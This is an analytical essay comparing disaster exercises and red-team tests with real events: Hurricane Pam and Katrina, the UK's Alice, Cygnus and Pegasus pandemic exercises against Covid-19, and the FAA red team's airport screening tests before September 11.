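The projections that IEM calculated from the flood and wind are a better test, and several were close. It expected 786,359 people to lose electricity, and about 881,400 did. It expected 57 chemical plants and nine refineries to shut down, and more than 50 plants and seven refineries did. But it underestimated the debris by more than 40 per cent. It also expected the storm to affect only 15 per cent of hospitals across the 13 parishes, but two weeks after Katrina only three of the 29 medical facilities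 in the two central parishes were fully working.

The exercise's score for destroyed buildings depends on which document one uses. Beriwal compared a projection of 233,986 collapsed buildings with the 250,000 homes Katrina destroyed, which is a close match. But FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), a news release from the last day of the exercise, projected 500,000 to 600,000 destroyed buildings. FEMA may have included buildings that were only damaged, but anyone scoring the exercise from the release would still find the projection about twice the actual number.

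The close match on shelters is partly luck. In the exercise, 36 per cent of the 1.9 million residents and tourists (684,000 people) left, and about 8 per cent of those who left went to public shelters. Before Katrina, at least a million people left, and about 6 per cent or less of them went to shelters. IEM underestimated how many people would leave and overestimated the share who would go to shelters, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

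The exercise was also only partly right about how the city would flood. In its scenario, water flowed over the levees but did not break them. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, said the state had left out a break after FEMA cut the budget. During Katrina, water flowed over levees and some of them broke. Knabb and colleagues write that most breaks occurred because water pouring over the top wore away the back of the levee, so the exercise was right about how most of them began. But a few walls gave way before the water reached the top.

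### Why the death toll was so far off

The projection of 61,290 deaths was about 50 times too high. Of the 1,392 deaths in the official count, 341 were direct deaths in Louisiana, such as drownings. The count doesn't give the state for most of the indirect deaths or for the 307 with no known cause, but subtracting the direct deaths in other states leaves at most about 1,200 for Louisiana. FOX Weather's *Remembering Hurricane Katrina, 21 years after one of America's worst natural disasters* gives the same official total, but notes that the exact number is disputed because records are incomplete. The National Hurricane Center's reports from 2005 and 2006 put the total at over 1,800.

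The usual explanation, that far more people left than the exercise assumed, accounts for only part of the error. The exercise assumed that 36 per cent of the 1.9 million people would leave. About 1.2 million would then have stayed, so 61,290 deaths meant that about 5 per cent of them would die. If 80 to 90 per cent had left, between 190,000 and 380,000 would have stayed. At the same death rate, about 10,000 to 19,000 of them would have died, which is still eight to 16 times the real number.

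Even this calculation probably overstates the evacuation's effect. Beriwal said that her rate of 80 to 90 per cent was not scientifically validated. *Written Testimony of Johnny B. Bradberry*, by the state's transport secretary, put the number who left at more than 1.2 million, and the committee put it at about a million. Those figures would be about 60 to 70 per cent of the 1.7 million residents that IEM counted, although the areas may not match exactly. If more people stayed, the death rate in the exercise was even further from the real one. But the calculation assumes that those who left faced the same danger as those who stayed. If people in the lowest areas were more likely to leave, the evacuation saved more lives than calculated.

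Katrina also took a different path from the invented hurricane, which passed west of New Orleans and put its most damaging side over the city. Katrina's centre passed about 20 nautical miles east of downtown, and most of the city probably had winds of only Category 1 or 2. A direct hit might have killed many more people. The exercise also assumed only about 21,000 rescue missions by boat and helicopter, while the Coast Guard alone carried out 33,500 after Katrina.

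Nobody can tell from Katrina whether a 5 per cent death rate would have been right for the storm in the exercise, but there was reason to doubt it beforehand. A FEMA planning document from 2001 described similar flooding, with 250,000 to 350,000 people stranded and possibly 5,000 dead in the city, a death rate of roughly 2 per cent. At the hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman treated a projection of 67,000 deaths as the toll if Katrina had hit New Orleans directly. A figure as exact as 61,290 can encourage this mistake because it looks like a measurement.

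### Whether the exercise made more people leave

Beriwal explained the low death toll differently. She wrote that officials had acted before Katrina "in light of the devastating fatalities projected in Hurricane Pam". If she was right, the projection helped prevent some of the deaths it predicted, so it should not be counted as a failed forecast.

The 36 per cent figure came from studies of how people in Louisiana behaved in earlier storms, and IEM adjusted it after asking each parish what was credible under its existing plans. It was an estimate of what would happen if nothing changed, but the state made an important change before Katrina when it finished a new evacuation plan in April 2005. The question is whether the exercise contributed much to that plan.

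Most of the evidence suggests that it did not. FEMA had found the original proposal for the exercise too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before landfall. Beriwal told the hearing, however, that three of the eight days still dealt with the period before landfall. Two months after the exercise, when Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans, people leaving the city sat in traffic for 12 hours or more. Governor Kathleen Blanco ordered a new plan the day after that evacuation. Bradberry led the task force that wrote it, together with the head of the state police, and he attributes its lessons to Ivan and Georges.

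The task force drew up a plan to address the causes of the traffic jams. Coastal areas would leave 50 hours before tropical-storm winds arrived, the next areas inland at 40 hours, and New Orleans at 30, when the state would also begin "contraflow", in which every lane of a motorway carries traffic away from the coast. The state had first used contraflow for Ivan, and the new plan extended it to two more motorways, leading into Mississippi. The state also had 1.5 million evacuation maps printed. *Brotherly advice*, a traffic analysis in Roads & Bridges, reports that the two added motorways carried nearly 160,000 vehicles before Katrina, more than 35 per cent of the recorded traffic out of the area. The drive to Baton Rouge took three hours at most.

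Jesse St. Amant, who ran emergency preparedness in Plaquemines Parish, gave the best evidence for Beriwal's view. He told the hearing that the exercise had slightly improved evacuation in his parish and had led to an evacuation guide sent to every address. In *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, another chapter of its report, the committee describes a guide with almost the same title as part of the publicity for the new traffic plan. St. Amant estimated that 93 per cent of his parish left. But neighbouring St. Bernard reported 92 per cent, and both parishes are so exposed that many residents would have left anyway.

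Beriwal also pointed to the first mandatory evacuation order in New Orleans's history. Mayor Ray Nagin issued it at about 9.30 on Sunday morning, less than 21 hours before landfall and more than 17 hours after contraflow began. His staff had started work on it only at noon on Saturday, and spent much of the time deciding whom to exempt. If city officials had taken the exercise's projected death toll seriously, they would presumably have had an order ready.

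At the hearing, Beriwal claimed less than in her written statement. She gave most of the credit to the weather forecasters and the media, and took "a small measure of comfort" in the thought that the exercise had motivated some officials. That is plausible, because people in Washington had the figure of 60,000 deaths in mind. FEMA quoted it in its briefing slides on the Saturday morning. But the new traffic plan and the forecast of a Category 5 storm, which weakened only just before landfall, are enough to explain most of the evacuation.

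Even if the exercise had persuaded everyone who left, part of its forecast could still be checked. It predicted that about 5 per cent of those who stayed would die, and that prediction does not depend on how many stayed or why. Katrina's rate was well below 1 per cent. If the original estimate was sound, the storm's track and the rescue effort must explain the difference.

### The topics left for later

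The planners could not cover everything in eight days, so they postponed many topics to later workshops. They held three more, the last ending on 24 August 2005, five days before Katrina. By then they had still not held the sessions on command, communications, security or feeding people.

Communications failed badly, which the committee's chapter *Communication Voids* calls one of the main reasons for governments' failures. St. Amant lost all contact with the outside world, and the satellite phones that the state eventually sent him did not work. Three weeks after the storm, some people were amazed to learn that he was alive. As for command, the committee found that the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, had either misunderstood the federal disaster plans or refused to follow them, according to the Jackson Free Press, a Mississippi newspaper. The committee also listed law and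 order among the problems that governments had long known about before Katrina made them real.

Some of the delay had trivial causes. FEMA postponed a session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. *Hurricane Katrina*, the committee's full report, criticises Louisiana for not giving more thought to filling such funding gaps itself. Governments also often fail to pay for what an exercise shows they need, as Britain did after its pandemic exercises.

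The outcome of the July 2005 workshop on transport makes it doubtful that the missing workshops would have prevented the failures. Participants agreed that tens of thousands of people would need buses after the flood, and that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before landfall. They reported that planning for this was "less than 10% done". New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. IEM delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, when the buses should already have been in place.

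All the witnesses at the hearing could say that the parishes were responsible first, then the state, then the federal government if the state asked for help. Wayne Fairley of FEMA said that officials had followed the plan for the buses without success. The committee concluded that no level of government had followed through. The governor, the mayor and the head of FEMA did not take part in the exercise. Mark Wallace, who helped to design it, told the committee's investigators that binding agreements would have been possible if they had.

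### What officials used

FEMA staff passed around copies of the unfinished plan as Katrina approached. Early on 28 August, the night manager at FEMA's national coordination centre reported that federal agencies had not yet dealt with several tasks the plan gave them. FEMA also placed IEM employees in the state and national emergency centres to remind officials of what they had agreed.

Several ideas from the workshops worked. Doctors and nurses screened survivors at large temporary medical sites, two of them at universities chosen in the exercise, and the Louisiana National Guard used lessons from the exercise about distributing food and water. The plan had no solution for patients trapped in flooded hospitals and nursing homes, though the exercise had shown that some patients would be trapped there.

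The best-known idea was the "lily pad" method. Crews would take people from rooftops to the nearest dry ground and go straight back for more, while others drove the survivors on to medical care. The committee judged it half successful. The crews brought thousands of people to dry ground, but many waited there for days without food or water because there was no transport. Beriwal quoted a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75 per cent of the plan to some degree. Under that estimate, the lily pad method counts as used even where the buses it relied on never came.

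## Britain's pandemic exercises and Covid-19

The planners of Hurricane Pam chose the right disaster, and British officials came close in 2016, when they rehearsed a small outbreak of a deadly coronavirus and then a huge influenza epidemic. Covid-19, which reached Britain in January 2020, was caused by a coronavirus but spread on the scale of the rehearsed influenza epidemic.

### Exercise Alice

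Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a lung disease caused by a coronavirus. By March 2016, it had killed at least 591 of the 1,652 people with reported infections. England's chief medical officer, Dame Sally Davies, was concerned about how the country would handle a large outbreak, so the Department of Health commissioned a one-day discussion exercise, held in London in February 2016. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016), 43 people attended, most from the department, the National Health Service (NHS) and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling infectious diseases.

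In the scenario, 60 apparently healthy people came back from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. Ten days later, three of them went to separate hospitals with what looked like flu. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

Participants agreed on who would be in command and how to treat patients. They argued most about how to keep infected and exposed people away from everyone else. The options included voluntary isolation at home, with daily contact from health staff, and enforced quarantine, perhaps in hotels. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak, but participants doubted whether doing the same would be legal in England. They did not choose between the options and asked for a plan comparing the costs and benefits of each.

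That plan was one of 12 actions in the report. Others were a briefing paper on South Korea, a live database of contacts, a method for taking samples from people outside hospital, and a procedure for running more antibody tests. All 21 participants who returned a feedback form agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim.

### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus, which ran from 18 to 20 October 2016, was much bigger. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the NHS, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (groups in which emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together). Most worked at their usual desks and communicated by phone and email. The exercise centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and ministers chaired two of them.

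The invented disease was "swan flu", a new influenza virus already in its seventh week in Britain. It would infect up to half the population, and a vaccine was on order but not yet available. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) gives a toll of 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths near the beginning and about 450,000 in an annex. The annex explains that the government's worst case was that 2.5 per cent of those infected would die, and that the designers lowered this to 1.5 per cent because Britain had a stockpile of antiviral drugs.

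The main conclusion was that British plans and resources were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", although one of the exercise's mock public statements said that "The UK is well prepared for Swan Flu". Some plans mentioned organisations that no longer existed, and others relied on staff's memories of the mild 2009 flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into care homes. Local officials doubted that the homes could cope, and they couldn't count the free places because private companies ran many of the homes. A preparatory exercise that August, called Cygnet, had not settled which care workers would get protective equipment from the national stockpile or how it would reach them.

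### What the exercises got right

| | Alice | Cygnus | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | MERS, a known coronavirus | A new influenza virus | A new coronavirus |
| Scale | 50 confirmed cases | Up to half the population | A pandemic |
| Starting point | The first three patients | Week seven | The first patients |
| Drugs and vaccine | None | Antivirals in stock, vaccine on order | None |
| Main problem | Finding and isolating contacts | Coping with the sick and the dead | Both |

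*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) compared these and other exercises with the state of the country in January 2020. It was the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which is chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired judge.

Several weaknesses found in Cygnus also appeared during Covid-19. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that Britain never ran out of protective equipment nationally but that some places ran short. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, said it had been difficult to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly, which is the distribution problem that Cygnet had identified.

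Cygnus only partly matched what happened in care homes. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in the month from 17 March 2020, many without a test for the virus. Cygnus had anticipated the discharges, but its two lessons about social care were about counting places and adding more, not about keeping the infection out of the homes.

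The number of deaths is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. By 2023, more than 225,000 British death certificates had mentioned Covid-19, which falls within the first range in the Cygnus report. But those deaths occurred over three years, with lockdowns and later vaccines, whereas the exercise's deaths came from a flu epidemic without a lockdown. The designers had also chosen a scenario close to the government's worst case, much as Hurricane Pam's designers chose their rainfall.

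### Rehearsing the wrong variant

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". However, an appendix to her report lists 14 key exercises between 2003 and 2018, of which six were about influenza and six about coronaviruses. Three of the coronavirus exercises were on SARS, two on MERS and one on an invented new virus. The remaining two of the 14 concerned Ebola and the treatment of dangerous infections in general.

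The largest exercises were about influenza, including one in 2007 with more than 5,000 participants, while those on coronaviruses mostly concerned a limited number of patients. In a 2015 exercise, a new coronavirus became an international emergency, but the exercise tested only how countries would share laboratory samples.

Officials had in effect sorted diseases into two groups. They saw coronaviruses as rare, deadly infections that specialist hospitals could contain, and by 2020 England had four new centres for such airborne infections, with two beds each. They equated pandemics with influenza, and the government assumed in its 2011 strategy that nobody could stop influenza from spreading. That assumption has some basis in biology, because influenza leaves little time to trace contacts. It usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, whereas the original Covid-19 virus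 took closer to five.

No exercise in any of the four nations tested a new disease on a pandemic scale, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Cygnus gave participants no chance to try to stop the virus, because by the seventh week of its scenario the virus was everywhere. During the exercise, Public Health England advised the public to carry on as normal, with schools open. The exercise's report came closest to considering a lockdown when it recommended that the education department study the effects of closing schools.

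Contact tracing and quarantine came up in Alice, but only for hundreds of people. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned for mass testing or contact tracing. Alice's action on testing might not have helped either. Hallett describes it as a plan to scale up diagnostic tests, but the original wording refers to serology, which detects antibodies. Antibodies often appear only a week or more after infection, so these tests are a poor way to find people while they are infectious.

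Rehearsing the wrong variant of a threat can still be useful, because some lessons don't depend on which disease arrives. Any severe pandemic would have overloaded hospitals and care homes, and staff would have needed masks and gowns. Other parts of the plan depended heavily on the disease being influenza. The antivirals that lowered the death rate in Cygnus do nothing against a coronavirus. Discovering this required going through the assumptions one at a time and asking what would happen if each were false. Hallett found that officials rarely asked such "what if" questions, and that nobody at the health department or Public Health England put the two 2016 exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease.

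Ministers did ask for broader planning once, in February 2017, when a National Security Council committee attended by Prime Minister Theresa May discussed the government's preparations after Cygnus. The committee agreed to consider whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow the virus, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. None of the three appeared in the work plan that officials drew up two months later.

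### What happened to the recommendations

The table of 12 actions at the end of the Alice report has a column for the person or body responsible, which the health department was supposed to fill in but never did. Wormald told the Inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of the actions and had not completed all of them. The unfinished ones included the paper on South Korea and the quarantine plan. The department had paused its work on quarantine in East Asia by September 2016 to save staff time, and that work was still on hold in 2020.

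The UK Health Security Agency, which replaced Public Health England, said in reply to an information request that several of the actions had been outside its predecessor's remit (UKHSA, 2023). It also listed MERS guidance that Public Health England had published. A note in each exercise report only suggested that the relevant organisations review the lessons and decide whether to act.

Few people who had not attended Exercise Alice saw its report. According to the department's records, no minister received a copy until 1 December 2020, after someone had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of the exercise only in the autumn of 2022, through the Inquiry. But Davies, who remained chief medical officer until October 2019, and her successor, Chris Whitty, had both attended.

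South Korea had meanwhile responded to its real outbreak by adding isolation beds and building a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It used them in January 2020. The contrast suggests that a government may learn less from a one-day discussion of another country's outbreak than from having one itself. It doesn't prove that Britain would have contained Covid-19 with a better plan, since the two countries differ in many other ways.

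Cygnus got more attention. In March 2017, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to deal with its findings by early 2018. By August 2017, a senior official was warning that the health department had not committed enough staff. In April 2018, ministers wrote that "a lot has been achieved" and set out another year of work. The committee that had ordered the work did not meet after February 2017, and the government effectively abolished it in July 2019. The readiness board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

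The immediate reason was Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, moved its emergency planners to Yellowhammer and paused most of their other activity. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that the no-deal preparations had left Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The preparations also increased stocks of critical medicines. Hallett accepted the benefits but noted that the pandemic work was already late when Yellowhammer interrupted it.

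By January 2020, the board had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. It had not finished the plans for expanding hospital and social care, or revised the 2011 strategy. A progress table from June 2020 shows 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons incomplete for the UK as a whole. In Scotland, eight were incomplete when the pandemic began.

The government described the same record more favourably. In October 2020, it told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each", according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records. This is compatible with the progress table, because starting work on a recommendation counts as acting on it. The statement cited the draft bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. This is the clearest case of an exercise making a practical difference.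 The bill was useful because officials could adapt it to a different disease.

The government published the Cygnus report on the day of that statement, four years after the exercise. *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus* (Dodds, 2020), a health department official's advice to ministers that May, confirms that the department had been refusing requests to release it. Care home companies and the Royal College of Nursing had therefore been unable to use its findings. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums had taken part in the exercise. The report's distribution list included all of them, but the Local Government Association obtained a copy only after another organisation had gone to court.

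### An American comparison

The United States ran a similar exercise much closer to the pandemic. In Crimson Contagion, a series of sessions between January and August 2019, federal and state officials responded to a simulated outbreak of a new influenza virus that travellers had brought from China. The scenario ended with 110 million Americans infected and 586,000 dead. The draft report, which the New York Times published in March 2020, described too little funding, confusion over which agency was in charge, and shortages of protective equipment, all of which had by then become real problems.

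Like Cygnus, the American exercise Crimson Contagion concerned influenza and showed many of the strains that Covid-19 later put on the system. But its draft report was dated October 2019, so officials had about three months to act on it before the first American case. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so its inaction is harder to excuse.

### Why the Inquiry still wants exercises

Hallett's criticism went beyond the two exercises of 2016. A 2003 exercise on SARS had already raised the issues of contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes, and these came up repeatedly in later exercises. Officials wrote reports on the exercises, but the reports did not materially improve preparedness. She concluded that the exercises had become "an end in themselves". They could also be falsely reassuring. Hancock said that when he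 heard about Cygnus and the readiness board, he assumed that "essentially everything was in hand".

She nevertheless recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She acknowledged that exercises are expensive, distract ministers from urgent business and may simulate the wrong event. But past exercises had found real gaps while there was still time to act on them, and she blamed the lack of follow-up on how the government handled the results. To fix this, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a published report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan naming who will do what. She also recommended that future exercises run from the first cases through several waves, and that a red team from outside government challenge the planning.

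Hallett also wrote that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had had this system in 2019 and had carried out the earlier recommendations. That is probably true of care homes and protective equipment. It is less certain for testing and lockdowns. Completing all 22 Cygnus lessons would still have left Britain with a plan for influenza, and better preparation for testing and lockdowns would have had to come from exercises that nobody held.

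### Exercise Pegasus

The next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, came nine years after Cygnus. Its main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence of a disease, its containment and the mitigation of its effects. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Every government department took part, with thousands of participants from all four nations.

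The design fixes two of the faults in Cygnus. Participants faced the disease from the beginning, when they could still try to stop it, and the disease was not influenza. The exercise still tested only one scenario, though the government says the lessons will apply to other diseases and ways of spreading.

Some old problems remained. Seventeen local resilience forums took part in Solaris, an exercise to prepare for Pegasus, and The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in a local government magazine, reports that they complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), a July progress update, reports that Scotland was still developing a pandemic plan for social care to test in Pegasus.

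The government has used the results faster than it used those from Cygnus. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) came out less than five months after the last main day of the exercise and draws on its early findings. It replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which was recommended for review after Cygnus, and sets out improvements for England to complete by 2030. According to the trade magazine National Health Executive, the plans include better services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies, and a draft bill covering all kinds of pandemic.

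Publication has been slower, with the department promising the full report on Pegasus for the winter of 2026, after a fourth phase on recovery planned for that summer. Under the Inquiry's three-month limit, the report would have been due by February 2026 if the exercise ended with the live play in November 2025, or by the autumn if it ended with the recovery phase. The government has also kept the health department as the lead on pandemics, as a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament (Dalton, 2025, *Disease Control*). The Inquiry had recommended giving that job to the Cabinet Office, partly so that someone outside the health department would check whether it had done the work.

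## Covert tests of US airport security before September 11

A red team attacks a defence that is already in use, so unlike an exercise such as Cygnus, it can find faults that nobody has written into a scenario. The name comes from the red side in military war games such as Sigma. Armed forces later sent such teams against real targets. In 1984, for example, the US Navy formed a unit called Red Cell to break into its own bases.

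After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990 to find out whether airport security worked under real conditions. The team had only four to eight members at a time. They went to major airports in the US and abroad and tried to get fake bombs and weapons past screeners, walk into secure areas, or leave a suitcase on a flight after its owner had got off.

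### Easy tests and realistic ones

FAA field offices were already testing the screeners, most of whom worked for security companies that the airlines hired. An airline could face a fine if a screener missed a standard test object, so the FAA kept these tests fair. Field inspectors had to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag and turn it so that it showed up clearly on the X-ray, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), which investigated the red team after the attacks. The red team hid its fake bombs among other things, as a terrorist would.

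Screeners did poorly even on the standard tests. Their miss rate was 13 per cent in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The FAA made its results secret in 1997. In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony to the Senate nine days after the attacks, an official could say only that detection had continued to decline in the 1990s and that screeners did worse as the tests became more realistic.

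Most of the publicly available figures on the red team come from Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined it in 1995 and led some of its missions. He told the official commission on the attacks that the team got through security up to 90 per cent of the time (Dzakovic 2003, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*).

| Testers | What they tried | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| FAA field inspectors, 1987 | Standard test objects past checkpoints | 20% |
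| Red team, Frankfurt, 1996 | Fake bombs in checked bags | 31 of 31 |
| Red team, 1998, according to Dzakovic | Entering secure areas at one large airport | About 85% |
| Red team, 1998, according to Dzakovic | Test objects past checkpoints at airports where field inspectors succeeded about 10% of the time | About 90% |
| Inspector general's staff, 1998–99 | Entering secure areas at eight large airports | 68% |
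| Inspector general's staff, 1999–2000 | The same, after publishing the first results | Over 30% |

Dzakovic was in a bitter dispute with his employer, and some of his figures have not been publicly confirmed. But the inspector general, who rejected several of his accusations, agreed that the team had found high failure rates throughout its existence.

The Frankfurt result is the best documented. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, reported that the team planned 60 attempts but stopped after 13 because screeners had found nothing. The team gave the airlines a few months to improve, then tried 18 more bags, and screeners missed those too. By the rule of three, 31 misses in a row are compatible with a detection rate of up to about 10 per cent, so Frankfurt's screeners were probably missing at least nine such bombs in ten. The result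 is weaker evidence about other airports. FAA officials had expected Frankfurt to do badly because its X-ray machines produced poor black-and-white images, and they wanted evidence to persuade Congress to pay for better equipment.

### What the FAA did with the results

Dzakovic accused his managers of burying the team's findings to protect the airlines. The inspector general found bad management but no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. The Office of Special Counsel concluded that the bad management had created "a substantial and specific danger to public safety".

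The red team sent a report of every trip to FAA headquarters, which passed summaries to the field offices and sometimes wrote to an airline demanding corrections. But headquarters usually didn't show those letters, or the airlines' replies, to the field offices that were supposed to check on the airlines, and it didn't track whether anyone had fixed the faults. The FAA also thought it could not fine airlines over the red team's findings, because the team's methods, which were closer to a real attack, went beyond the criteria that screeners had been told to expect.

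After Frankfurt, FAA inspectors did train the airlines' screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, and officials pressed the German government to add more layers of security. Nobody told the red team about this, which helps explain why Dzakovic believed that nothing had happened.

Another of Dzakovic's accusations, about advance notice of tests, is harder to settle. In August 1999 the team's manager told members to contact local FAA staff before testing explosive-detection machines. The manager said he wanted to avoid wasted trips, since the machines were often out of order. Dzakovic gave notice on two trips, and the screeners caught every test object. When he stopped giving notice, they went back to missing most of them. The inspector general compared all the team's tests and found a slightly higher failure rate after the instruction. But Dzakovic said that most members had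 ignored the instruction and that the test objects had become harder to spot. If so, the comparison doesn't show how advance notice affected the results.

The FAA's measure of progress was also misleading. It combined the results of tests with standard objects and tests with realistic bombs, and in 1999 the FAA ran more of the tests with standard objects, which were easier, and fewer with realistic bombs. If screeners catch 80 per cent of standard objects and 20 per cent of realistic bombs, the combined score is 50 per cent with equal numbers of each test. It rises to 65 per cent if three-quarters of the tests use standard objects, even though no screener has improved. The GAO found that the FAA had reported progress this way when there was none.

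Lasting improvement would have been difficult anyway, because screeners rarely stayed long enough to benefit from training. Many earned $6 an hour or less, and could often earn more at the airport's fast-food restaurants. Turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent a year, and in St. Louis it reached 416 per cent. In 1996 Congress had ordered the FAA to certify screening companies, which would have made the companies answerable for their staff's performance. The FAA still had not issued the rule needed to do so in September 2001.

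The inspector general's tests of access to secure areas had a better outcome. His staff published their results in November 1999 and began testing again the next month, and their success rate at getting in fell by about half. Publication and a prompt retest may have helped, though the second round may have been less demanding.

### Whether better screening would have stopped the hijackers

On 11 September 2001, 19 men boarded four aircraft at three airports and hijacked them. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Dzakovic said the attacks had vindicated the red team's warnings.

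The team was right that screening was weak, but the hijackers may not have needed weak screening. The FAA did not forbid knives with blades under four inches, and the airlines' checkpoint guide expressly allowed them. *Adaptation*, a section of the 9/11 Commission's final report, says that in 1993 the FAA rejected a ban on all knives. Small blades were hard to detect, and more sensitive metal detectors would have caused many false alarms and longer queues.

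Video survives from only one of the airports, Washington Dulles. Three of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 set off a metal detector there. Two of them also set off a second one, so screeners checked them with a hand-held detector and let them through. If the screeners had found a short knife, the rules would have required them to give it back.

The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded in *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* that the hijackers had designed a plan to work at any checkpoint and "did not count on a sloppy screener". The staff's working hypothesis was that several of the men carried permitted knives, partly because hijackers had bought two folding knives that investigators did not find among the belongings the men left behind.

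Strict screening might still have caught a banned item. The guide banned box cutters, though it did not explain how to tell one from a permitted utility knife. Betty Ong, a flight attendant who phoned from American Airlines Flight 11, reported what seemed to be Mace, an irritant spray that passengers could not carry without the airline's permission. The staff thought the plan might have collapsed if several of the men had failed to board. But a screener who took away a spray or a box cutter would normally have let its owner continue to the gate, perhaps still carrying a legal knife.

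The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the hijackers chose airports for their poor security, and the routine test scores don't suggest that they did. The commission's *Notes*, the endnotes to its report, record that Newark's screeners met or exceeded the national average in every category, while those at Dulles and Boston's Logan Airport had mixed results. The red team had not tested Logan's checkpoints in the two years before the attacks.

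The red team's work would have been more relevant to the September 11 attacks if the hijackers had used a gun. Dzakovic said that more than two-thirds of the guns in one national study had got past screeners, and that an early FAA summary had mentioned a shooting on Flight 11. The 9/11 Commission judged the report of a shooting to be a mistake. Neither of the two flight attendants who phoned from the plane mentioned a gun, and witnesses said the man in the supposed shooting victim's seat had been stabbed.

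### The crews' instructions

Once they were on board, the hijackers faced crews who had learned not to resist. Under the FAA's "Common Strategy", crews were supposed to accommodate hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. This was a reasonable lesson from scores of hijackings since the 1960s. The hijackers had usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. Stronger cockpit doors would not have helped much under this strategy. Early in 2001, a pilots' representative said that if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck, "I'm going to open the door."

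No known red-team test covered these instructions. At the request of the Office of Special Counsel, the inspector general reviewed the team's records and found four main kinds of test, all done on the ground. They covered checkpoints, objects in checked bags, explosive-detection machines, and whether airlines removed the bags of passengers who did not board. The team's special studies of access to secure areas, new equipment and sniffer dogs were also done on the ground.

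The bag test assumed that attackers want to survive, which was false on September 11. Removing an absent passenger's suitcase does not stop a bomber who is willing to die on the plane. A computer system that chose passengers for extra checks had the same flaw. It selected 10 of the 19 hijackers, but staff only scanned their checked bags for explosives or held the bags until the men had boarded.

FAA officials had thought about suicide hijackings since at least March 1998. In briefings to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, they played down the danger because they had "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". In the mid-1990s, though, French commandos had stormed an airliner whose hijackers are thought to have planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. A flight simulator exercise would have shown what happened when a crew followed the Common Strategy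 with a hijacker who could fly and made no demands. The FAA might not have changed the strategy as a result, since it usually acted decisively only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot.

United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth plane, shows how much depended on the assumption. Its passengers learned by phone that hijackers had flown planes into the World Trade Center. About half an hour after the takeover, they attacked the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field instead of reaching Washington. The hijackers' weapons were similar to those on the other flights, but these passengers knew that cooperating would not save them.

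### Success rates and the number of attempts

After the attacks, Congress made a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), responsible for screening. The TSA created its own covert-testing team, with a system for tracking whether anyone had acted on the results. It excluded all former members of the red team, and the Office of Special Counsel objected that the investigation had blamed the red team's managers, not its members. The new programme started slowly. Government Executive's *TSA falls short in evaluating aviation security programs* (2003) reported that only 1 per cent of nearly 50,000 screeners had faced a covert test, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2003) found little data of any kind on how well screeners performed.

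In June 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, had carried fake explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 96 per cent. The acting head of the TSA lost his post. Official figures remain secret, but in 2017 ABC put the failure rate in a new round of tests at around 80 per cent.

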